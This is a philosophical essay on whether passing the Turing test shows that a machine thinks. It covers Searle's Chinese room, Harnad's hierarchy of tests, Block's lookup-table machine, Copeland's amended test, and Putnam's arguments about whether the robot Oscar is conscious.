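The American philosopher John Searle tried to show how a machine could pass without understanding anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he argued against researchers who claimed that some programs literally understood stories. One such program, by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. People say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention whether he did. Schank's program could give the same sort of answer because it had stored information about restaurants. Searle used the term "strong AI" for his opponents' general view that a computer with the right program really has a mind and doesn't merely simulate one.

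Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes and handing certain characters back. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another a set of questions, the characters he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program". Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the people outside write them so well, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. When the people outside give him stories and questions in English, he answers equally well, but this time he understands them.

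In the Chinese case, Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand Chinese. He doesn't, so running the program isn't enough. A computer could therefore pass a Turing test in Chinese by running this program without understanding anything.

Searle allows that machines can think, since he says that we are machines ourselves and that chemistry quite unlike ours might also produce a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a broader conclusion, that minds must result from biological processes which computers can at best simulate, but his case against the Turing test requires only a program that passes without understanding.

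The *systems reply*, which Searle heard at Berkeley, holds that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. On this view, the man doesn't need to understand Chinese himself, just as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head does.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head, and even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either.

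Searle's opponents may then say that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He objects that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it would pass the Turing test, when the dispute is about whether that test is adequate.

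Searle is right that his opponents can't simply appeal to the test, but they can make a similar complaint about him. He reports that *he* doesn't understand Chinese, and they agree. They think something else in his head does, and he may be unable to report on that.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who accepts much of Searle's argument, concedes in *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001) that a second mind of this sort is logically possible, but he finds it very hard to believe. If we taught someone with no mathematics to solve quadratic equations by rote, he argues, we would not expect another mind to appear in that person's head and understand the equations. This comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because the rule for quadratic equations fits on one line. A program that could discuss anything in Chinese would be far more complicated, and our instincts about it may be very unreliable.

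The systems reply therefore leaves it uncertain whether the room is a case of passing without understanding. If it is, passing does not guarantee understanding. The story is a much weaker objection to Moor, who never claimed such a guarantee. Searle supposes that somebody has written a program good enough to pass, and he doesn't estimate how likely unthinking machines are to have one.

Searle agrees with Moor that behaviour is evidence. If a robot behaved just like a human being over a wide range of situations, he says, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But if we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, we would stop supposing so, just as we would if we discovered Moor's hidden operator. Since every digital computer runs a program, while hidden operators are rare, Searle's condition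 would cancel the evidence for every machine that Turing proposed to test.

Whether we should doubt that a machine thinks once we learn that it runs a program depends on the dispute about the Chinese room. If the systems reply is correct, this discovery gives us no more reason for doubt than learning that our neighbour's thoughts depend on neurons.

Some of Searle's critics argued that it is only fair to judge machines by their behaviour, since that is how we judge whether other people understand Chinese. He answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. Proudfoot's complaint against Moor rests on a similar distinction. It is hard to judge evidence for understanding while we disagree about what understanding is.

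### Harnad's ladder of tests

If conversation is limited evidence, we can also test a machine in other ways. Kaas (2023), in *Transcendence*, defends the Turing test as evidence for a certain kind of intelligence, but says that intelligence has many dimensions and that we should test it in as many formats as possible. Harnad had already arranged several tests in a hierarchy, with each test including everything in the one below.

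Harnad reasons that many different mechanisms can produce the same small piece of behaviour. There are more ways to build a machine that plays chess than one that also does everything else people do. So the more a machine has to match, the fewer mechanisms could match it, and the less likely we are to have credited the wrong kind with a mind. Harnad calls machines with only a few abilities "toys" and leaves them off the ladder.

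The lowest test, T2, is typed conversation. It is far harder than anything in Turing's forecast, because Harnad requires the machine to be indistinguishable from a human pen-pal to everyone it writes to, for a lifetime if necessary. In *The Annotation Game* (2008), he complains that counting how many interrogators a machine fools amounts to the kind of Gallup poll that Turing had called absurd. A lifetime of letters is much better evidence than five minutes of typing, because a machine is unlikely to stay lucky for that long and its correspondents have years to notice a trick.

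Harnad thinks the Chinese room undermines a T2 pass only when the thing that passes is just a computer running a program. Ordinarily the only way to be sure whether something has a mind is to be that thing, and Searle can't be a computer. But people who think the right program is enough for a mind also think it doesn't matter what runs the program, so Searle can run it himself and tell us that he doesn't understand.

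T3 adds everything people do with their bodies. A machine that can only exchange messages may talk well about the moon, but it can't go outside to see whether the moon is visible tonight, or dig up truffles and explain how it found them. A robot that must do such things as well as we do, and also talk about them, gives us many more chances to spot a failure.

T3 also bears on what the machine's words mean. Harnad holds that the symbols in a computer have meaning only because we interpret them, unless they are directly connected to the things they are about, which he calls *grounding*. A robot that can recognise a hamburger, pick it up and notice that it is burnt has a connection between word and thing that Searle lacked in his room.

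Searle had already rejected this idea. He imagined himself inside a robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he received came from a television camera and some of those he handed out moved the robot's arms. To him they were just more symbols, and he still understood nothing. Harnad replies that Searle can't take over the work of cameras and limbs by following rules, as he can with a program, so his failure to understand doesn't show that the whole robot fails to understand. This is the systems reply again, except that the system now has parts Searle can't memorise.

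Harnad suggested enclosing a photograph with a letter, because a mere computer could not respond to it sensibly. Chatbots now comment on photographs easily. But a digital photograph reaches the program as a string of numbers, which Searle could also process by rule, so commenting on one falls well short of passing T3.

Larry Hauser objected that Harnad's position was incoherent. Harnad holds that a machine would need a robot's abilities to pass T2, yet he accepts passing T3, but not passing T2, as sufficient evidence of a mind. If he is right about the abilities, anything that passes T2 must have them. Harnad answered that the link between conversation and bodily ability is only a hypothesis. If it is true, passing T2 is indirect evidence of the abilities that T3 tests directly. If it is false, a program alone might pass T2 for a lifetime, and he thinks Searle has shown that such a program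 has no mind.

The next level, T4, also requires the machine to work like us on the inside. Its parts may be synthetic, but its nervous system must match ours so closely that surgeons could swap parts between the two. T5 also requires the same biological molecules. These tests would rule out a robot that behaved like a person through a quite different mechanism.

Harnad doubts that we need evidence from the brain. Surely only some details of the brain are essential to having a mind, but he sees no way to tell which ones except through behaviour. Suppose a doctor sees activity in one small area of a comatose patient's brain and concludes that the patient is conscious. She can trust this sign only because earlier patients with the same activity woke up and repeated what people had said at the bedside.

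Harnad supports this with a story in which you discover that nine friends you have known for forty years were all manufactured. Three would pass T3 but not T4, three would pass T4 but not T5, and three would pass T5. He asks which of them should lose their civil rights, expects you to answer that none should, and concludes that T3 is decisive.

Most people probably would give that answer, but it doesn't show that T4 and T5 add nothing. Taking away the rights of a friend who has a mind is a terrible mistake, much worse than letting a mindless robot keep its rights. We might therefore protect all nine even if we were less sure that some of them have minds. Harnad notices this difference in a footnote about switching off a computer pen-pal, but he doesn't apply it to the nine friends.

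We also have good reason to be more confident that the friends most like us have minds. Searle says that we credit dogs and apes with minds partly because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. Each of us knows of one brain that goes with a mind, our own. A friend with the same kind of brain is more like that case than a friend with silicon in place of a brain, even if we can't say which similarities matter.

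As a machine passes harder tests on the ladder, we have more reason to think that an unthinking machine would have failed. We still can't measure how often an unthinking machine would pass, and Harnad believes that even T5 would leave room for doubt about whether the machine feels anything, a question Turing had tried to keep apart from the question about thinking. Harnad compares this doubt with one about whether particles that nobody could ever observe exist. Once physicists had explained all the data, the existence of those particles would make no difference to anyone, but if we wrongly decided that one of the nine friends had no feelings, it would matter a great deal to that friend.

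## The view that it matters how the test is passed

Harnad's harder tests leave a machine fewer ways to pass without thinking, but up to and including T3, passing depends only on what the machine does. In Copeland's amended test, it also depends on how the machine does it. The main reason for wanting such a test is that we can imagine a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in an enormous table.

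### The lookup-table machine

In the preface to the 1956 collection *Automata Studies*, the American mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy took Turing to have defined thinking as the ability to deceive a human questioner. They objected that a machine could do this with a "dictionary" that gave a response to every possible input, and that we would not ordinarily say such a machine thinks. They therefore wanted a definition of thinking to mention "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses".

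The dictionary has to take account of the whole conversation so far, because the right answer to a question such as "Why?" depends on what was said before. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined a gramophone the size of a planet, holding a hundred trillion recorded answers. He wrote that its designer would have to record whole sequences of conversation, not just single replies.

Block, whose 1981 version is the best known, explained how programmers might build the machine for an hour-long test. They first list everything an interrogator could type as an opening remark and write one sensible reply to each. They then do the same for everything the interrogator could type after each reply, and carry on until they have covered every conversation that fits into an hour. To keep the replies consistent, Block suggested that they imagine how one particular person, such as his aunt, would answer.

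McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives an example of a table-lookup machine in conversation. The interrogator remarks on how sunny it is, and the machine finds this opening in its table and types the stored reply, that the forecast was for rain. When the interrogator admits to having lied about the sun, the machine looks up the conversation so far and types the next stored reply, "I guess I pass the first part of the test!", without having worked anything out.

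McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, points out that the machine could pass only under certain conditions. Block's aunt would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the programmers must store a delay with each reply. The test must have a time limit set in advance, or the programmers could never finish the table. The interrogators must not compare notes, since any two who typed the same remarks would get identical replies.

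Block concluded that the lookup-table machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. He compared it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without being intelligent. But a radio only carries the interrogator's words to somebody who thinks of an answer. The machine's programmers may have finished their work years before the test, so the capacity to reply sensibly belongs to the machine.

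This makes the machine a counterexample to the repaired behaviourist definition, which says that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anybody says. Block replaced that definition with *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. Psychologism holds that some ways of producing the right behaviour are not good enough, but it does not require a machine to process information as we do.

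### The size of the table

Suppose that an interrogator has 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn. There are then 1,000 possible conversations after one turn, a million after two and a billion after three. The machine's replies do not add to the number, because it has only one reply to each remark. The totals for twenty and thirty turns are:

1,000<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>60</sup>

1,000<sup>30</sup> = 10<sup>90</sup>

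The sun contains about 10<sup>57</sup> atoms. If the programmers could store each twenty-turn conversation on a single atom, they would need nearly a thousand suns. For thirty-turn conversations, which two quick typists could finish in a quarter of an hour, they would need about ten billion times as many atoms as there are in the observable universe.

A thousand remarks per turn is also a very low estimate, because the interrogator doesn't have to be sensible. McDermott allows each remark up to 500 characters, which gives about 10<sup>989</sup> possible remarks, nearly all of them gibberish. He then restricts the interrogator to the 10,000 commonest words, a few invented ones and a little punctuation. That still leaves about 10<sup>367</sup> remarks for a single turn. On these figures, a conversation of fifty exchanges would require a table with about 10<sup>18,350</sup> entries. (McDermott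 gives 10<sup>17,500</sup>, which is less than his own figures imply.)

### The reply from practical limits

Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper suggests how Turing might have answered Shannon and McCarthy. In the 1952 broadcast, Newman said that it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that made the Manchester computer find the best move in chess by analysing every possible variation, but that the computer would take thousands of millions of years to find it. Turing replied that this "time factor" was the one question that would involve "all the real technical difficulty". He evidently cared only about what a machine could do in a reasonable time.

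Copeland reads Turing's claim as covering only the actual world, so the lookup-table machine is not a counterexample if nobody could build one. Copeland writes in *How Did Alan Turing Propose to Test Whether a Computer Can Think* that the machine could pass only in "a sort of fairyland" with very different laws of nature. In our world there may not be enough atoms for the table, and the machine would take so long to search it that the interrogator might die after the first few replies.

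The search could be somewhat faster if the programmers arranged the table as a tree, because the machine would then follow only one branch at each turn. But a store with the mass of a thousand suns and the density of our own would be so wide that light would take about three-quarters of a minute to cross it. Copeland is right that the delays would give the machine away.

This is a good answer to Block if passing is only supposed to be a reliable sign of thinking in the actual world, because a machine that nobody can build will never mislead anybody. It fails if passing is supposed to define thinking or logically guarantee it. McDermott agrees that Turing was not offering a definition but says he doesn't see what difference other possible worlds make. They matter because an imaginary machine is enough to refute a definition or a logical guarantee, even if nobody can build it.

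However, anyone who defends the test by appealing to practical limits accepts that a machine could produce perfect answers and still not think. If Copeland's reply succeeds, passing is a reliable sign of thinking because the universe is too small for one unthinking way of passing. Similarly, a bank can check gold coins by weighing and measuring them as long as forgers have no other metal of the right density, but what makes a coin gold is the metal it contains. Copeland's reply therefore doesn't refute Block's psychologism, and it leaves open which other ways of passing involve no thinking.

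### Shrinking the table

Block had two answers to the complaint about size. One was that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that a table of any size could fit into something as small as a head. The other was that programmers might find tricks to make the table smaller. The machine could have a limited vocabulary, get confused, or sometimes ramble regardless of what the interrogator said. He imagined a machine that combined a fairly small number of conversation trees with tricks like ELIZA's, and thought it might do as well in the test as most people.

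McDermott doubts that tricks could help enough, and gives an example of what happens when programmers start using them. Early in the conversation, the interrogator says, "My name is Pradeep", and promises to ask about it later. A pure lookup-table machine needs a separate, complete tree of later conversations for every possible name. Programmers could save an enormous amount of space by storing the name in a labelled location and using a single tree for everybody. But the machine would then store information from one part of the conversation and use it in another, which is a little closer to remembering the name than a pure lookup table comes.

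If programmers kept shrinking the table in this way, they would eventually have to deal with grammar, general knowledge and how people change topics. McDermott says this would be ordinary research in artificial intelligence, and that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". He therefore insists that anyone who relies on the lookup-table machine must mean the full table. Our confidence that the full table doesn't think does not automatically extend to a program small enough to build, which would need a separate argument.

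Programmers could also leave out most of the table. Suppose they could store 10<sup>60</sup> of the 10<sup>90</sup> conversations of thirty turns. If the interrogator chooses among the thousand remarks at random each time, the chance that the conversation is in the table is one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Real interrogators are more predictable, since many begin by saying hello. But a few odd questions would take most conversations outside the table, and the chance of staying within it falls rapidly as the test gets longer.

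### Doubts about the example

McDermott also questions whether even the full table would be as mindless as a toaster. Suppose cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a human mind, and we accept that it thinks. Programmers often speed up a program by storing the results of calculations it would otherwise repeat. Another program could do this automatically to the model of the mind, replacing one computation after another with stored results until only a table remained. Every version would give the same replies. McDermott argues that if we credit the original program with mental states, we should credit the table with them too, so we can't dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

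McDermott excludes tables that people write by imagining every conversation, as in Block's story, because these would just record what the writers thought. But it isn't clear why a table compiled from a thinking program is any better. A child who reads 56 off a multiplication table has not multiplied seven by eight, though whoever compiled the table has. The thinking could likewise all have happened while the computer was filling in the table. McDermott can ask at which step the thinking disappeared. There may be no particular step, but the thinking could still be gone by the end, just as a man can go bald by losing one strand of hair at a time.

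McDermott's series of programs makes it hard to defend a sharp rule about how a machine should produce its answers. The program at one end works out its replies, the one at the other end looks them up, and those in the middle do some of each.

In *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim* (2024), the Polish cognitive scientist Paweł Łupkowski argues that the whole family of examples fails as an objection to Turing's test, because it attacks a definition of intelligence that Turing never gave. He groups the lookup-table machines with Searle's Chinese room because each matches questions to prepared answers by their form alone. (This is a little unfair to Searle, whose rule book could contain any program, not just a list of answers.) Łupkowski borrows the psychologist Donald Hebb's distinction between a creature's inborn potential to learn, the ability it shows in life, and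 its score on a particular test, and he takes the imitation game to measure only the score.

This defends Turing against the lookup-table machine, but it concedes a lot. If passing shows only that a machine is good at passing, then a pass gives us no evidence about whether the machine thinks. Block was also attacking behaviourism in general, and his example would count against it even if Turing had never written about machines.

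Łupkowski's second argument is that no machine could have an answer to everything. It uses a mathematical result that he and Andrzej Wiśniewski published in 2011 about a question game based on the Turing test. In each round, the interrogator asks a question and sets a condition that the answer must meet. The machine loses if it ever fails to give a correct answer, and the interrogator decides when to stop.

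For some questions with infinitely many possible answers, no program could list all the answers, even if it ran for ever. Łupkowski and Wiśniewski proved that if the language of the game contains even one such question, any game that a machine has won so far can be continued so that the machine loses. A stubborn enough interrogator will therefore always beat the machine, even without knowing in advance which question it will fail on.

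Łupkowski takes this to undermine the idea of a complete system of conversation. But Block's machine never has to play the unlimited game. Its test ends after an hour, so its table is finite, and its replies have to be sensible, not correct. When the interrogator asks the fatal question, the machine can reply that it has no idea, as Block's aunt might. Łupkowski also accepts that every machine loses the unlimited game whether or not it thinks, so losing would not show that a machine is merely looking up its replies.

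### Copeland's amended test

If a machine could pass the test in the wrong way, we could add a condition that rules this out. Copeland proposed such a test in *Artificial Intelligence* (1993). In outline, it keeps Turing's condition that the machine's output must pass for a human's, and adds a second condition on how the machine produces that output. The lookup-table machine and a machine whose answers come by radio from a person in the next room both meet the first condition but fail the second.

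The second condition requires the machine to work out what to say, true or false, in a way that could count as thinking. It allows deception, as Turing did, and a machine may need a good deal of intelligence to tell a convincing lie.

Nobody can check this by asking more questions. Maguire, Moser and Maguire prove a simple version of the point in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence*. Suppose an observer puts a finite number of yes-or-no questions to a sealed box and concludes that it can solve a certain problem. For any question the observer did not ask, we can describe a second box that gives the same answers as the first to everything the observer asked but gets that question wrong. The observer would reach the same conclusion about the second box and be mistaken. An observer who instead rejects every box would be mistaken about the boxes that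 can solve the problem.

Maguire and colleagues think tests can still be useful. An examiner can't ask a student everything, but she can set unpredictable questions that draw on different parts of the subject and build on each other, so that it is hard to pass without having learnt it. They suggest that even a signal from a distant solar system could make us very confident that somebody intelligent had sent it. Passing a good enough test of output can therefore make it very unlikely that a machine is cheating. But applying the second condition directly requires looking inside the machine, which researchers are starting to do with language models.

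We can rule out the full lookup table without looking inside anyone or anything. Looking inside may seem unfair, since we never inspect our friends' brains before deciding that they think, but here it isn't needed. A human brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> or 10<sup>15</sup> connections between its neurons, far too few to hold even the twenty-turn table with its 10<sup>60</sup> conversations. No computer yet built could hold it either. The second condition is therefore of little practical use against the machine that inspired it. Its main use would be to exclude smaller machines that use cleverer tricks, and for that it has to be more specific about what a machine may do.

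### How alike the insides must be

The obvious way to make the condition specific is to require the machine to produce its answers as we produce ours. We then have to say how closely it must resemble us, which we can do in several ways. The formulations below are not Copeland's.

The strictest version requires a thinker to have something very like neurons. It would exclude the lookup-table machine and almost every computer that is not a copy of a brain, so it would nearly settle whether machines can think before anyone had tested one. It would also, implausibly, rule out thought in any alien without something like neurons. In his later essay, Copeland imagines extraterrestrials who impress us with their mathematics and poetry but have only a seething mixture of gases in place of a brain. He thinks we might become fully convinced that they think, because of how they live and deal with us,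 even if we never understood what the gases were doing.

Copeland's example makes it hard to insist that the aliens can't think, though it doesn't prove that they do, since we could be convinced and still be wrong. Someone who denied that they think merely because they had no neurons would need to explain what neurons do that nothing else could, and Copeland points out how little neuroscientists know about what happens in our brains when we plan a trip to the beach.

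A less strict version ignores what the machine is made of but requires it to follow the same steps as we do. But people do not all follow the same steps. To add 398 and 247, one person adds the columns and carries the ones, while another turns the sum into 400 plus 245, and both are thinking. Perhaps everybody shares some more basic method for understanding remarks and choosing replies, but nobody can yet write it down, so nobody could check whether a machine followed it. The gaseous aliens would probably fail this version too, because their mathematics might reach the same theorems as ours by a route that no human would take.

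The loosest version requires only a broadly similar organisation. Perhaps the machine must store information about the world and about the conversation, and combine the two to work out what to say. The aliens could meet this condition whatever the details of their gases, but the full table could not, because it doesn't combine anything. But ELIZA also comes close to meeting it, since it stores phrases and some of the user's earlier remarks, and combines them in its replies. A machine with a labelled location for Pradeep's name would meet it too.

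ELIZA fails the first condition of the amended test under serious questioning, so it is not a counterexample to the test as a whole. It shows only that the second condition, in its loosest form, does not exclude much. A program might still pass the amended test by using thousands of tricks, each about as clever as ELIZA's. A defender of the test could require the machine's knowledge to be general, so that what it uses to answer a question about trains also helps with one about lateness or holidays. That condition is better, but generality comes in degrees, and people's knowledge is often less general than they think, as when a student who can solve a problem about apples is baffled by the same problem about pressure.

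In another proposal, which McDermott describes, David Dowe and Alan Hájek required a machine that passes to be of reasonable size, so that it must have compressed its information about the world. For instance, it would have to store a method for adding instead of a separate answer to every sum. This requirement has the great advantage of not mentioning human beings, so a gaseous alien could satisfy it as easily as a person. It also works well with a demanding test of output, because a small machine that can discuss anything for hours can't be relying on stored conversations and must be exploiting patterns in language and in the world.

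There is still some doubt about whether to measure a program itself or the shortest set of instructions that would generate it. McDermott's table, unpacked automatically from a program that models a mind, would be too big for the universe, but it may pass if we measure only the instructions for producing it, which might fit on a computer. Dowe and Hájek presumably want to measure the table itself, which would fail. Even a compact program might not satisfy Searle, who would say that he could follow its instructions without understanding a word. He would make the second condition so strict that no machine could meet it just by running a program.

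Like defenders of the systems reply, Copeland denies that Searle's failure to understand Chinese shows anything about whether the program understands it. But he doesn't accept the program's claim to understand Chinese as proof that it does. He thinks Searle's story leaves the question open. If so, the story doesn't show that running a program is one of the wrong ways to pass the test.

### Copeland's later defence of Turing

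In his later writings, Copeland defends Turing's original test without the extra condition. In *The Turing Test*, he says that if enough interrogators can't tell the computer from the human being, we should conclude that the computer thinks. In the 2004 introduction, he judges that no objection to the test succeeds. In his later essay on Turing, he calls the test unrefuted and the only viable proposal for finding out whether a computer can think.

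Copeland compares the Turing test to a driving test. The examiner cares how the candidate handles the car, not what internal processes produce the driving. The comparison helps if thinking, like driving, is an ability that somebody has whenever they can do the right things. But Copeland agrees that the lookup-table machine "obviously" does not think, although in an imaginary world it would do all the right things in conversation. So he can't believe that thinking is like driving in this respect.

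His other comparison is with an academic exam. If you fail, you may have had flu, but if you pass "fair and square", you have shown that you know the material. He reintroduces the second condition by saying "fair and square". A student who reads the answers off her sleeve has passed, but not fairly, because of how she produced them. We usually check for this by searching students' sleeves or setting questions they could not have prepared for, not by studying their brains.

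Copeland's two positions are therefore closer than they look, since both exclude the lookup-table machine. The amended test does this by adding a condition, and his later defence does it by considering only machines that could exist. They still differ about real computers, because on the later view a computer that passes thinks and nobody needs to examine its program, whereas on the amended view an examination might show that it had passed in the wrong way.

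Which view is better may depend on where we put the burden of proof. One version of the amended test requires us to show that a machine produces its answers in the right way before we credit it with thought. We would then have to withhold judgement on the gaseous aliens until we understood how they worked, even after years of friendship. A more generous version credits anything that passes a demanding test, unless we discover that it passed in the wrong way. We would credit the aliens with thought at once, but if we later found that the gases were only relaying messages from a crew in orbit, we would attribute the poetry to the crew instead.

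The generous version is close to Moor's view that passing is good evidence which later discoveries can defeat. It fits most of what Copeland says about aliens, and it doesn't require a machine to resemble us. But it needs an account of which discoveries should change our minds. The crew in orbit and the full table are easy cases, but a program in the middle of McDermott's series is harder, because two people could know exactly how much it works out and how much it looks up and still disagree about whether it thinks. Copeland believes we then have a decision to make.

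## The view that the remaining question calls for a decision

Putnam had come to a similar conclusion in 1964, almost thirty years before Copeland proposed the amended test. He discussed a robot that does far more than pass the Turing test and asked whether it would be conscious, which for him covered thoughts as well as feelings. He found fault with the arguments that the robot must be conscious, that it can't be, and that we could never know. He concluded that the question has no answer until we decide how to treat the robot.

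### Robots with a mind-body problem

Putnam imagines a community of robots who speak English, do experiments and build theories, but at first know as little about their own insides as an ancient Greek knew about the nervous system. When one of them sees a ripe tomato, it goes into an internal state that leads it to call the tomato red. If it later learns that a tomato it called red was a green one under a red lamp, it says that the tomato only looked red. But it never says that something only seemed to look red, because in the robots' English, as in ours, any state that a speaker can't distinguish from something looking red counts as something looking red.

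Putnam imagines that, after some centuries, robot scientists discover that things look red to a robot when one of its switches, flip-flop 72, is on. Some robot philosophers say that seeing red simply is having flip-flop 72 on. Others reply that the two must be different, because a robot can report that a thing looks red without ever having heard of flip-flops. We have the same debate about minds and brains, and Putnam thinks it will arise for anything that uses language, has senses, and can learn how it is built only by investigating. So even if our sensations seem quite unlike anything in our brains, that doesn't show that we have something robots lack.

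The philosopher Kurt Baier objected to the comparison because a person says that something looks red because she knows she is having a certain sensation, whereas flip-flop 72 merely causes the robot to say it. Putnam answers that the robot's reports need not be so automatic. The robot might keep quiet, look again when somebody asks whether the red is the same shade all over, or want to tell the other robots. Its "knowing" plays the same role in its behaviour as knowing plays in ours. Putnam puts "knowing" in quotation marks because it may not be real knowing if the robot isn't conscious, and he hasn't yet said whether it is.

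Baier also claimed that some sensations are painful in themselves. He argued that a jangling in a robot's body can't be pleasant or painful in itself, because an engineer could reprogram a robot that acts as though the jangling were pleasant to act as though it hurt. Putnam did not find it obvious that any human sensation is painful in itself. Hensel, in *From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back*, supports him with the example of acquired tastes, which become pleasant only with training. Putnam added that if a robot's pleasure were a complicated state of its whole brain, it might be impossible to turn that same state into pain.

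### Oscar

Putnam then introduces Oscar, a robot who is psychologically isomorphic to a human being. Oscar's internal states are related to each other, to what he senses and to what he does in the same way as ours, though his parts may be quite different. For example, if insults tend to make people angry, and anger tends to make them lash out unless they have a good reason not to, then Oscar has a state that insults tend to produce and that tends to have the same effect on him. One way to build him might be to copy a brain's network of neurons using flip-flops.

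Being isomorphic is different from behaving alike. Putnam points out that two people can obey the same psychological laws and still behave differently, even after similar childhoods, because the laws are only statistical and people differ in temperament. A machine could also behave like a person without being isomorphic to one. The lookup-table machine would pass the Turing test, but it has no state that functions as anger or belief.

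So when a machine passes the test, we know much less about it than Putnam assumes about Oscar. He also assumes that physics and chemistry could in principle explain every human movement that psychology explains, so that we are physical systems as much as Oscar is. He chose these assumptions to be as favorable as possible to the view that a sufficiently complex robot would have to be conscious. Even if he is right that Oscar's case calls for a decision, a chatbot's may not, because we could still have a great deal to find out about the chatbot.

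Putnam did not want to make Oscar conscious by definition. He used "psychology" for a science of behaviour that could apply to an octopus or a robot whether or not it was conscious. The mechanical mice that Claude Shannon built to model a theory of conditioning had a psychology in this sense, but nobody thought they were conscious.

### Reasons for saying that Oscar is not conscious

According to one argument, a robot only plays back behaviour, as a gramophone plays a record, so when we laugh at its joke we are enjoying the programmer's wit. Block says much the same about the lookup-table machine, and Putnam agrees that a robot with only a library of prepared routines would be uninteresting. But Oscar can learn. We can suppose that he began as helpless as a newborn and grew up among people, so a joke he makes at thirty may be one his programmer has never heard.

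Another argument is that a robot has no character of its own, because somebody could reprogram it tomorrow to behave in the opposite way. Putnam compares this with a brain operation that turns a criminal into a good citizen. If the patient can still learn and change, and perhaps even go back to crime, the surgeon hasn't made him into a monster. Oscar's programming can be changed to the same extent as a person's character.

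A third argument says that Oscar's states are merely physical and ours are not, which assumes the answer.

These arguments rely on the robot having a designer who fixed its behaviour in advance. Putnam observes that we might discover the same about ourselves. If superintelligent creators turned out to have made us and anticipated everything we say, the arguments would imply that none of us had ever been conscious. *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) claims more generally that every objection to experience in machines counts equally against experience in humans. That would defeat many bad arguments against Oscar's being conscious, but it wouldn't give us a reason to think that he is. Each of us still has evidence of our own consciousness that we lack for his.

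### Ziff's argument from life

Putnam gave more attention to an argument he had heard from the American philosopher Paul Ziff. Ziff argued that only living things can be conscious, and that we tell whether something is alive from how it is built, not how it behaves. Suppose something in the garden looks and grows like a flower, but when you take it apart you find gears and miniature furnaces. You would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Oscar is also full of machinery, so by this argument he is not alive and can't be conscious.

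Ziff's published version of the argument is about language. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) explains that he thought phrases like "feels tired" make literal sense only when applied to living creatures. In his view, a robot might take things but could not literally borrow them. Because we could build a robot to act tired after lifting a feather, Ziff concluded that its behaviour depends on its maker's whim and is no evidence of how it feels.

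The feather is a poor example against Oscar, since a robot that needed to rest after lifting a feather would not be psychologically isomorphic to us. Putnam answered the main argument by imagining a second robot, made of soft material like living tissue, with the same psychology as Oscar and built for the same purpose. Ziff may have to say that the soft robot is alive and conscious while Oscar is neither. Putnam could not believe that the meaning of "alive" required this, and he was sure that many other English speakers would agree.

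He also explained why the flower example is so convincing. Plants don't do much, so we naturally judge whether something is a real plant by its structure. When something acts like a person, we give far more weight to how its behaviour is organised. The two criteria give the same result for people but different results for Oscar, which is why some of us find it obvious that he is a machine and others find it just as obvious that he is alive.

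Another of Putnam's replies is weaker. He argued that "Oscar is alive" can't be a contradiction, because we can imagine a robot in love but not a married bachelor. Being able to follow a story about a loving robot doesn't prove that there could be one, though, since we can also follow a story about a mathematician who squares the circle with ruler and compasses, which is impossible.

*Why Life is Necessary for Mind* defends Ziff's conclusion with an argument that depends less on gears. It argues that we understand what animals and people do by the needs and interests they have because they are alive, such as food and safety, while a robot has only its designer's purposes. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg, who thought it was "protoplasmic chauvinism" to refuse to count a rational machine as a person, partly agreed. He said ELIZA's real trouble was that it could not care, not that it didn't understand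 its users. This is a good reason to doubt that ELIZA thinks. It is less clear that the same reason applies to Oscar, who has states that work in him exactly as hunger and fear work in us. Ziff's defenders would say these are not real hunger and fear, but they would need a further argument to show it.

### Reasons for saying that Oscar is conscious

Putnam thought the case in favour of Oscar was no better. Some materialists held that a sensation is a process in the brain. Suppose they are right, and that when a person has a sensation of red, her brain is in state P1. In the same situation, Oscar is in a different physical state, P2. Oscar doesn't have the sensation if it is P1, but he does if it is the state of being in either P1 or P2. We can't tell from the materialists' theory which to choose.

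On a more promising account, a word like "angry" gets its meaning from its place in a rough theory of human behaviour that we all pick up as children. According to this theory, for example, insults provoke anger, and most people find strong anger hard to control. Since Oscar fits the theory as well as we do, he would be angry in exactly the same sense as we are.

Putnam objected that theories can turn out to be false. Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and when they gave up the theory, they concluded that phlogiston didn't exist. If "pain" got its meaning from a theory in the same way, it would make sense to say, "I think I have a severe pain, but I'm not sure", because psychologists might refute the theory next year. Putnam found this absurd. He also pointed out that we use "pain" to report how we feel, and that this use is part of what the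 word means, so a theory about how pain is connected to other things can't supply the whole meaning.

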